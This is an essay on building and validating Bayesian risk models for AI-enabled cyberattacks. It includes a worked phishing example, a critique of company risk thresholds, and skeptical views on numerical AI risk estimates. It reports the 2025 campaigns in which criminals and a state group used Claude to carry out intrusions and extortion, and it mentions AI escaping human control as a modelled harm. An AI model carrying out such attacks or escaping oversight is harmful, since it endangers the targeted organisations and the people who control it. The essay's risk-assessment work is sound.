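# Shared Threat Models and Incident Data for Validating AI Risk Models

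## What a Bayesian risk model is and what validating one means

A risk model is a structured estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Nuclear engineers have used risk models since the 1970s, and actuaries use them for floods. More recently, a small group of researchers has started building them for advanced AI, to cover harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control.

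AI developers already test their systems for dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software. Such a skill causes damage only if somebody uses it against a target and the target's defences fail. A risk model describes these steps between the test score and the damage. Part of the demand for such models comes from regulators. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define the phrase.

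Some of the new risk models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on those pointing to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine for the research organisation SaferAI, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose using such networks to judge when cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable, and call for shared threat models and investment in incident data. How far that call is right depends on what it takes to test such a model, which is easiest to see with a very small one.

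### The risk equation

Safety engineers usually follow a definition that Kaplan and Garrick gave in 1981. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, summarise it, a risk consists of a scenario, the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequences. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into a product:

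**risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole chain of steps succeeds × harm per success**

Multiplying attempts per year by a pure number and by, say, dollars per success gives dollars per year. Murray and colleagues split the frequency further, into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

The probability in the middle causes most of the difficulty. An attack works only if every step works, so the analyst multiplies the probability of each step *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. Five independent steps with an 80% chance each all succeed about 33% of the time. But if one underlying skill decides all five, an attacker who succeeds at one succeeds at the rest, and the figure is 80%. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, according to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, even though an AI system that is good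 at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

The equation also yields an average, which doesn't distinguish a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion from a certain yearly loss of $10 million, since both average $10 million a year. So Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range on each quantity, using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting and combining such judgements. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and records the results. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses, from which they can estimate "an X% chance of damages above $Y".

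Filling in the equation first requires a threat model, which describes one path to harm: who or what acts, on which target, by which steps, and with what result. Touzet and colleagues note that threat modelling usually assumes an adversary who intends the harm. With AI, the actor may be the system itself. A threat taxonomy is an agreed set of categories for naming and sorting threats or their steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue widely used in cybersecurity, sorts attackers' moves into 14 tactics, including Initial Access (getting in) and Exfiltration (getting the data out). If two companies file the same kind of break-in under the same heading, they can add their counts together without first having to work out whether they are counting the same thing.

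### A small phishing network

In one example threat model, criminals email a company's staff, hoping that a reader will hand over a password. The company's filter stops some of the messages. A compromise here means that a reader hands over a password.

The network for this has three variables, or nodes, each with the states yes and no: whether AI wrote the message, whether the message passes the filter, and whether it compromises its reader. Arrows run from authorship to the filter, from authorship to compromise, and from the filter to compromise. All the numbers here are fictitious.

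| Who wrote the message | Share of messages | Chance of passing the filter | Chance of compromise, once past the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A person | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

No arrow points to authorship, so it needs only a prior probability, the 40% that holds before anyone has looked at a particular message. Each of the other nodes needs a conditional probability table. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) defines this table as a collection of probability distributions, one for each state of the node's parents, which are the nodes that point directly to it. The filter's table has two rows, 0.30 and 0.20. The table for compromise has four rows, two of which are zero because a message that the filter stops compromises nobody.

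To get the overall chance of a compromise, multiply along each path and add:

0.4 × 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.012 + 0.0048 = 0.0168

Each message therefore has a 1.68% chance of causing a compromise, or about one in 60. This probability is the middle term of the risk equation. If 50 gangs each send 2,000 messages a year, and a compromise costs the company $2,000 on average, the expected loss is 100,000 × 0.0168 × $2,000, or $3.36 million a year.

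If people had written every message, the chance that a message ends in a compromise would be 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008, and the loss would be $1.6 million. This is the baseline risk, the estimated risk if AI gave attackers no significant help. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that comes from using AI. In this network, an AI-written message is 3.75 times as likely to end in a compromise as one written by a person (0.03 against 0.008). AI could also let attackers send more messages, but the network doesn't include this kind of uplift because it fixes the total at 100,000.

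The arrows point from causes to effects, but the calculation can run the other way, and this is where Bayes's rule comes in. Suppose the company's security officer learns that a certain message got past the filter. Of all messages, 12% are AI-written and pass, and another 12% are written by people and pass. So the chance that AI wrote this one goes up from 40% to 50%. Then the officer learns that the message compromised its reader:

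P(AI wrote it | compromise) = P(AI wrote it and compromise) / P(compromise) = 0.012 / 0.0168 ≈ 0.71

The 40% was the prior and the 71% is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. AI-written messages make up 40% of the phishing but should account for about 71% of the compromises.

New evidence can also change the tables themselves. Jackson and colleagues, in the Berkeley white paper, suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it were a data set of a certain size. Suppose an expert puts the chance of compromise from an AI-written message in the inbox at 10%, with confidence worth 50 messages. That counts as 5 compromises in 50. If the company then observes 60 compromises in 1,000 such messages, the new estimate is (5 + 60) / (50 + 1,000), or about 6.2%. If the expert's confidence had been worth 5,000 messages, the new estimate would have been about 9.3%. Where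 data are thin, the choice of weight can matter more than the data. Still, the method's main attraction is that it combines judgement with observation. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, calls it an ideal representation for combining prior knowledge with data.

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Without the arrow from authorship to compromise, the network implies that once a message reaches the inbox, who wrote it makes no difference to the chance of compromise. Analysts still try to leave out arrows where they can because the tables grow quickly. For example, a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent a filter that learns from last month's attacks while the attackers learn from the filter.

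### What a test has to record

To validate its network, the company needs counts of messages sent and compromises, and a record of whether AI wrote each message.

The count of messages is the exposure, meaning the amount of use or number of attempts from which incidents arise. Without it, we can't tell whether 1,680 compromises reflect a 1.68% success rate on 100,000 messages or a 0.168% rate on a million. Aviation regulators set limits per unit of exposure. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues cite this rule as a model for AI thresholds, but the equivalent of a flight hour for AI misuse is much less obvious.

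The company will probably miss some compromises. An incident's reporting probability is the chance that it is recorded if it happens. If staff report only half of their mistakes, the log will contain 840 compromises, and an analyst who treated that as the true count would reject a network that was exactly right.

Authorship is the easiest item to leave out of a log, and omitting it does more harm than one might expect. We can compare the network above with one in which authorship makes no difference. In that second network, every message has a 24% chance of passing the filter and, if it passes, a 7% chance of compromising its reader.

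| Expected count, per 100,000 messages | Original network | Rival network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written messages sent | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Messages past the filter | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Compromises | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Compromises from AI-written messages | 1,200 (71%) | 672 (40%) |

A company cannot tell the two networks apart using a log that omits authorship, however long it keeps the log. Ten years of perfect records of messages, filter decisions and compromises would fit both equally well. Heckerman lists the handling of missing entries among the strengths of Bayesian networks, and the software will still output 71%. But if authorship is missing from every record, that 71% comes from the assumptions that went in. Someone who thought the two networks equally plausible at the start should still think so after seeing the log.

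Which network is right matters little to an insurer pricing this year's losses. But if the AI-written share of messages rises to 80% next year, the original network's estimate becomes 2,560 compromises, while the rival's stays at 1,680. Anyone deciding whether to restrict an AI writing tool therefore needs to know which network is right.

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, though definitions vary across databases and laws. The original network produces 1,200 such incidents a year, and the other 480 compromises are ordinary crime. A database that accepts only AI incidents can't test the 71% either, because every compromise in it involves AI. Testing that figure also requires records of the ordinary crimes, kept in the same log and with the same care over who wrote what.

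A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the 22,320 messages a year in the example that reach an inbox and compromise nobody. A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps on a path to severe harm. A stolen password that does a hospital very little harm in itself, but is the first step of an attack that shuts its wards, is both an incident and a precursor. Precursors interest risk modellers because they should be far more common than the catastrophes they precede, but the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues finds that neither near misses nor precursors are well documented for AI.

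### Checking, calibrating and validating

People who have "checked" a risk model may have done any of several quite different things.

They may have checked the arithmetic. Engineers call this verification, and an article in SIAM News (2010) describes it as confirming that a computation accurately approximates the results of the underlying mathematical model. If an analyst forgets to multiply the second path by 0.6, the phishing network gives 0.020 instead of 0.0168. A colleague can find that mistake without knowing anything about phishing. Verifying a large simulation takes substantial work, but it only establishes that the answer follows from the inputs.

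Or they may have calibrated it. On the very simple reading that Trucano, Swiler and colleagues (2006), in *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis*, offer, to calibrate is to adjust the parameters until the output agrees as well as possible with a set of data. The change from 10% to 6.2% above was a calibration of one table entry. (Forecasters use the word differently. They call a person well calibrated if the events to which that person gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, which one can only learn by testing.)

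Validation means testing whether a risk model represents the real risk well enough for its intended use. Trucano and colleagues describe it, in simple terms, as quantifying our belief in predictive capability by comparison with data. The process in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) includes assessing how uncertain the predictions are and providing information on how to improve the assessment, so validation need not end in a pass or a fail. The result also depends on the intended use. Both phishing networks are good enough for this year's insurer, but at most one is good enough for next year's regulator.

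Calibration and validation both compare a risk model with data, but the data used to calibrate a model can't also validate it. Suppose last year's log shows 1,680 compromises in 100,000 messages, and an analyst sets the tables so that the network gives 1.68%. The network will then match last year's log perfectly. The rival network and countless others would match it too, since the network has five adjustable numbers and the log supplies only one rate to fit them to. Calibration guaranteed the match, so the match is not evidence that the network is right.

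The usual remedy is to hold some data back. The analyst fits the tables to the records from January to June, writes down what the network implies for July to December, and only then looks at the later records. Where records are few, statisticians rotate the portion they hold back, but in any one round they use each record either for fitting or for testing. Backtesting applies this method to history by comparing a risk model's output with past events that nobody used to build it. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes backtesting as a way to calibrate predictions against past values. Calibration is a good use of old records, but the modeller then needs other records for validation.

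In AI risk models, test data can also leak in through experts, who supply much of the input and follow the news. If a cybersecurity specialist raises an estimate because of a famous attack last spring, that attack has already influenced the model, even though it was never entered in a data set. Backtesting against that attack would then make the model look more accurate than it is.

Held-back data also come from conditions similar to those behind the data used for fitting. A network that does well on July to December has been tested only on this company, this filter and this year's criminals. That result doesn't show how well it would do after the AI-written share doubles, or how well a similar network would do on the sabotage of a power station.

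For the most severe harms, there is no data to hold back for testing. Actuaries can compare a flood risk model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and preventing them is a large part of the models' purpose. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest partial validation, which means testing one component at a time, for instance with a controlled trial.

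In a trial by Heiding and colleagues, cited in the Berkeley white paper, 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing drew clicks from 12%. Such a trial provides evidence for the last column of the phishing network's table, the chance of compromise once a message is in the inbox. But a click doesn't always lead to a stolen password, and AI's apparent uplift depends on whom it replaces, since it is large compared with an ordinary spammer and absent compared with an expert. The trial doesn't inform the other columns, because researchers who send the messages themselves don't learn what share of real phishing AI writes.

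## The case for shared threat models and incident data first

AI companies have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, once their systems reach a level of danger they call a threshold. In the Berkeley white paper, Jackson and colleagues studied the cyber thresholds of companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They found that the thresholds describe intolerable outcomes but lack robust methods for measuring them. They try to fix this, and end by calling for shared threat models and incident data.

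### The trouble with company thresholds

Much of the trouble is that companies word their risk thresholds vaguely. Microsoft's threshold for high risk is "meaningful uplift" for an attacker of low to medium skill. Amazon's is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled one, and Google's is "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks. None of these phrases includes a number, so two evaluators could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results, and neither could prove the other wrong. A few companies have been more specific. Magic, an AI coding company, refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed a more than twofold gain in productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

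The choice of baseline can also hide risk that builds up over several releases. According to the white paper, most frameworks compare a new AI system with the AI systems people can already use. Suppose a company's threshold is a 50% improvement in attackers' success rate over existing AI, and each new system brings a 20% improvement over the last. No release crosses the threshold, yet after five releases attackers succeed about 2.5 times as often as they did at the start. If the company had measured against the baseline risk, meaning the risk without significant help from AI, the third release would have crossed the threshold.

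Jackson and colleagues also object to treating a threshold as a yes-or-no line and to not specifying whether the user is a novice or an expert. They think the companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and too little on common ones.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached this level. That statement would fit a 2% chance or a 60% chance, but OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It has since rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A threshold without a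 probability can therefore trigger precautions, but outsiders can't use it to work out how close the next model is to the threshold or to check whether a rating was right.

The white paper analysed the 2025 versions of these documents, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A forum post on that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also called the lower threshold, High, "pretty vague" and pointed out that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach. A rewrite may not fix the vagueness, since OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the cyber risk partly as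 "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

Jackson and colleagues propose to break each threshold into variables and connect them in a Bayesian network. Their phishing example includes nodes such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering", which together determine whether an employee opens a malicious email. Once the network's probability tables are filled in, "meaningful uplift" could become, for example, a rise from 2% to 6% in the chance that a novice's attack succeeds. The white paper's sample threshold, which is meant to illustrate the method, still contains the words "rapid or dramatic shift", and they admit that it keeps some of the faults they criticise.

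There is no standard way to turn an evaluation result into a probability, a gap in the method that the white paper acknowledges. A model that solves 76% of a set of hacking exercises does not have a 76% chance of breaking into a bank, and the white paper has no formula for converting one figure into the other. It therefore argues in its conclusion that adopting and validating these networks will depend on protocols for expert elicitation, validation standards and shared threat models. These in turn require investment in incident data, mature evaluation practices and common scales for likelihood and impact. Common scales matter because companies can't compare their results if "severe" starts at $10 million for one and $1 billion for another.

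*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that several companies have already built threat models into their risk management. But few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A private threat model can help a company choose its own tests without helping anyone else check or compare the results.

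### Seven tests of a network

Jackson and colleagues accept that no objective data set exists for intolerable AI risk, so they suggest adapting seven tests from *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013). Pitchforth and Mengersen had worked with Australian customs experts on a network to estimate how long arriving passengers take to get through an airport, and they needed to know whether to trust it. They borrowed their tests from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

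The white paper gives AI examples for five of the seven tests, leaving out convergent and discriminant validity. The table below covers all seven. Pitchforth and Mengersen don't sort the tests by what each requires, so the last two columns are inferred from their list of questions.

| Test | What it asks of an AI cyber risk model | Agreed threat model needed? | Incident data needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
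| Nomological validity | Does the network fit established accounts of how cyberattacks unfold? | Yes | No |
| Face validity | Does it look right to experts? | No | No |
| Content validity | Does it contain all the relevant factors and states, and only those? | Yes | No |
| Concurrent validity | Do its parts match the same parts of related networks, or its outputs match other measures of risk? | Yes | No, but they help |
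| Convergent validity | Does it resemble other networks for a similar threat? | Yes | No |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from networks for a different threat? | Yes | No |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what attackers go on to do? | Yes | Yes, in the full version |

Nomological validity comes first because it produces a map of neighbouring research, which supplies the comparisons for later tests. For cyberattacks, the analyst can check the network's arrows against published "kill chains", which list the steps of an attack in order. A network may fail this test and still be right if AI has changed how attacks work. Pitchforth and Mengersen allow for this, but they want an argument for why the network falls outside existing research.

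They consider face validity the weakest test. Modellers often ask the experts who supplied the numbers whether the network looks right, and those experts rarely reject their own estimates. The remedy is to have one group of experts build the network and another judge it.

Content validity requires a complete set of states for each node as well as a complete list of nodes. A node whose only states are "more than twelve people" and "fewer than twelve people" cannot represent exactly twelve. In an AI network, a node with only the states "no AI" and "AI advises a human attacker" cannot represent an attack that AI mostly carries out itself. Whether the list of factors is complete depends on the threat model, and a team that checks its network against a list it wrote itself will find nothing missing.

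Pitchforth and Mengersen assess concurrent validity by comparing part of a network with the same part of another network, preferably one built from data. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the network's outputs with other measures of risk, such as results from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. But they also recommend using red-teaming results as inputs, and if the same exercise supplies both the inputs and the comparison, a match proves very little.

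The airport network should resemble one for cargo moving through a seaport (convergent validity) and differ from one for students moving through school (discriminant validity). If two teams estimate the yearly chance of a major AI-enabled ransomware attack at 5% and 20%, they may disagree about the world, or the second team may be counting extortion in which nobody encrypts any files. Only an agreed threat model can rule out the second explanation. The best comparison for the discriminant test is a closely related network. If a network for AI-enabled phishing has the same tables as one for ordinary phishing, it doesn't represent any effect of AI. The white paper would have made a stronger case for shared threat models if it had worked through these two tests.

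Six of the seven tests need an agreed threat model, and only one needs incident data. That one is hard to replace, because networks built on the same experts' opinions can resemble each other and all be wrong. Pitchforth and Mengersen point out that even predictive validity has versions that need no data, such as setting a variable to an extreme value and checking that the output makes sense. For example, a network should give zero compromises when there are zero phishing messages. The fictitious company's original phishing network and its rival, which both gave 1,680 compromises a year, would pass this test too, even though AI-written messages are more dangerous than human-written ones only in the original. Pitchforth and Mengersen don't claim that such checks are enough, and they treat validity as something that builds up over many tests, few of which a network passes or fails outright.

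### What predicting the 2025 attacks would have taken

As examples for a predictive test, Jackson and colleagues name two attacks in which the attackers used Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

The first is the "vibe hacking" campaign. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

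The second is an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

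Jackson and colleagues ask whether an existing network would correctly predict such events "when fed the relevant prior data". Answering that requires a network whose nodes, arrows and tables were fixed and dated before the events. The nine networks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* came out in December 2025, and the white paper followed in January 2026. By then, Anthropic had already reported both campaigns. Applying these networks to the 2025 attacks now is therefore backtesting, and what the experts had already read about the attacks could bias the results.

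The inputs must also come from before the attack. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player hacks into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A tester who used the November score in a network to "predict" a September attack would invalidate the test, perhaps without noticing. The attackers used Claude, so the tester would need Claude's scores instead. In a shorter account of the espionage case, Anthropic mentions evaluations in which cyber capabilities doubled in six months, but the tester would have to confirm that those results existed before the cut-off date.

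The prediction also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic wrote that it had predicted these capabilities would keep evolving, but that the speed surprised it. That prediction was right about the direction, but it couldn't be scored because it had no date or probability. A usable prediction might give a 10% chance that, between July and December 2025, an AI developer or a government will document a campaign that uses AI for most of the tactical work, targets at least ten organisations, and includes at least one confirmed intrusion.

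Suppose one network gives this a 10% probability, a rival gives it 40%, and we find them equally plausible at the start. If the campaign happens, Bayes's rule raises our confidence in the rival from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, our confidence falls to 40%. Both outcomes are informative, so the tester has to choose the period in advance and count that period even if nothing happens. A tester who looks only at famous attacks will favour whichever network gives the highest probabilities, and a network that always gave 100% would win every time. Jackson and colleagues' wording, "as new incidents occur", doesn't rule out this mistake.

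The records of the two campaigns would also need work before anyone could score a network against them. The espionage campaign had roughly 30 targets, but we know only that "a handful" of the attacks succeeded. Three successes would be a rate of 10%, and six would be 20%. For vibe hacking, we have the number of organisations potentially affected but not the number that the criminal attacked without success, so we can't calculate a firm success rate for either campaign. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude, so the record might not include a similar campaign that relied on another company's model.

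Even the basic description of the vibe hacking case is open to argument. The white paper places it in early 2025 and describes the criminal as having limited technical skills. Anthropic's November report dates the findings to June, and its August report calls the operation sophisticated and mentions that the criminal gave Claude Code detailed attack methods. Whether an analyst codes this attacker as a novice or an expert changes how much uplift the case appears to show. Skill may also be the wrong thing to record. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted a year of AI-enabled attacks by MITRE ATT&CK technique and came to doubt that technical sophistication is a good guide to how dangerous an attacker is. And because the criminal threatened to publish files but never encrypted them, two teams could disagree over whether a ransomware network should have predicted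 the campaign.

Future tests will have more cases to draw on. Malpedia, an online malware catalogue, lists 37 activity labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

### How much has to come first

The white paper's call for incident data can mean at least three things. The mildest is that the data improve the estimates. A stronger claim is that some tests can't be done without the data. The strongest is that the data must exist before anyone starts modelling, and it is easy to read the white paper's conclusion this way.

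Jackson and colleagues clearly hold the first view, and the text also supports the second. They write that adoption and validation "will depend on" shared threat models, among other things, and their version of the predictive test can't be run without incidents. Even so, they say the field needs investment in collecting data, and they don't ask for a finished data set.

The white paper doesn't support the strongest claim. The authors recommend Bayesian networks partly because the method can cope with scarce data, and they write that such networks "do not require a history of catastrophic failures". They would use expert opinion where data are missing. They built small "toy" networks and expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized ones that answer narrow questions. Other passages give the claim some support. The authors call cyber risk a suitable place to start because building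 a network needs a strong evidence base, and they warn that there may be too little data for a complex network to say anything meaningful about a threshold. That is a reason to keep early networks simple and their claims modest, which fits the advice to start small.

They also acknowledge that independent, rigorous data collection could fill the gaps but may be expensive and slow. The network then needs regular updates, including to its structure as attackers change their methods, or it becomes obsolete. Delay could be harmful in a field where OpenAI's score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in three months. Data also can't determine how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

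They also concede that industry reports, a major source for baselines, may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products. They would deal with this by combining many sources, which works if the sources err in different directions. But if five security vendors each overstate phishing by 30%, the average of their figures is also 30% too high. The white paper's phishing case study takes several of its figures from Proofpoint, which sells email security, though it also uses complaints to the FBI and a British government survey. Cybersecurity has better records than most areas of AI risk, but the authors concede that there is little or no information on AI-enabled incidents.

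## The case against numerical estimates of AI risk

Calls for better incident data rest on the assumption that good enough data would make numerical estimates of AI risk worth having. Some researchers doubt this, at least for the worst risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify a figure for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and that governments shouldn't act on existing figures.

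They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as an aid to companies, and they see a role for forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects. But governments have to justify limits on people's freedom to the people affected. If a government bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk of extinction, the businesses hurt by the ban can fairly ask where the 10% came from.

### Three routes to a probability

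Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. A Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps a forecaster with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will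 lose control of it.

Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government, and nobody has an equation for those. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and even a correct estimate wouldn't establish whether people would stay in control.

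That leaves subjective judgement. In their view, a forecaster who relies on it still needs past cases or a theory, and the only difference is that the forecaster doesn't have to explain how these lead to the number.

### What a forecaster's record can show

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risk, in which participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other. Some were AI experts. Others were "superforecasters", generalists who tend to have training in forecasting methods. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them:

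| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so the table shows disagreement rather than accuracy. In other subjects, experts have tended to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting, which is some reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates. However, people who are good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting extinction.

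Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the accurate one would get the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score.

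These numbers are so large because the two forecasters get different questions, and luck hides the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the same assumptions. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in areas like fraud, where there are thousands of such risks to check, but not for extinction.

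They suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and because the forecasting community overlaps with the community that worries about existential risk. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That may be fair in a debate about restrictions, but someone building a risk model has to worry about both overestimates and underestimates.

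The tournament's results are less damaging to the cyber models of Murray and colleagues, whose experts estimate narrower quantities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. A trial can check some of those estimates within months. Still, the tournament suggests that discussion and money may not get experts to agree, and experts who do agree may share a bias.

Forecasts of AI milestones are easier to score, but they can be of little use for policy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. A forecast of "a major AI-enabled attack" would have the same weakness if the question writers chose a definition because it was easy to check.

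### Methods built for parts that wear out

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, approaches the problem from safety engineering. Engineers can give a valve a failure rate because valves fail at random and someone has measured how often. Software fails systematically. A design flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise, until someone changes the design. Machine learning makes the problem harder because an AI model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem.

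Khlaaf also objects to assessing a general-purpose model without saying what it is for. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. A chatbot has many possible uses, and she considers its risk "intractable" to evaluate without a defined setting. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) makes a similar point about general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, where its development can be too complex for established methods, which are limited to specific contexts.

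Khlaaf grades risks herself, one application at a time, by giving each hazard a severity and a frequency, from "frequent" to "improbable". In her example, a skin cancer classifier that performs badly on non-white skin gets the second-highest grade on both scales. Her later work also accepts numbers. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) present early nuclear risk analysis as a model, citing the engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They object that AI companies are deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear, whereas Starr thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with quantifying the risk.

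A network that models phishing against one kind of company largely meets Khlaaf's demand for a defined setting, unlike a single figure for all the harm a general-purpose model might do.

### Which objections incident data could answer

Better records would help most with the lack of past cases. An analyst with records of thousands of frauds has a reference class much like a car insurer's. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the records can contain only smaller events and precursors. Analysts could use these to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, as they use small asteroids to estimate the risk from large ones, but only if they also had a tested theory of how often small AI incidents grow into large ones.

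Data are less useful when attackers and defenders adapt. Criminals change their methods when a filter starts to catch them, and a hospital that reads about an attack may fix the weakness, whereas a valve behaves the same after an engineer publishes its failure rate. Jackson and colleagues note in a workshop paper that catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK assume human attackers with relatively stable characteristics, and don't account for AI systems that act as attackers themselves. Records of common fraud can stay useful if new ones arrive faster than the methods change. But a catastrophe may depend on an AI system with abilities that no earlier system had, in which case even perfect records of earlier systems could mislead.

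The third objection is that no list of scenarios is complete. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) favours quantification but accepts that it is impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm. If an analyst models nine kinds of attack and adds up the expected losses, the total omits any tenth kind. It can be relied on as a lower bound on the true risk only if the nine estimates aren't too high and don't count any loss twice. Suppose each estimate is $10 million a year, which is double the true figure. The total is $90 million, but the true loss from the nine is $45 million, so $90 million is a lower bound only if the missing scenarios add at least another $45 million.

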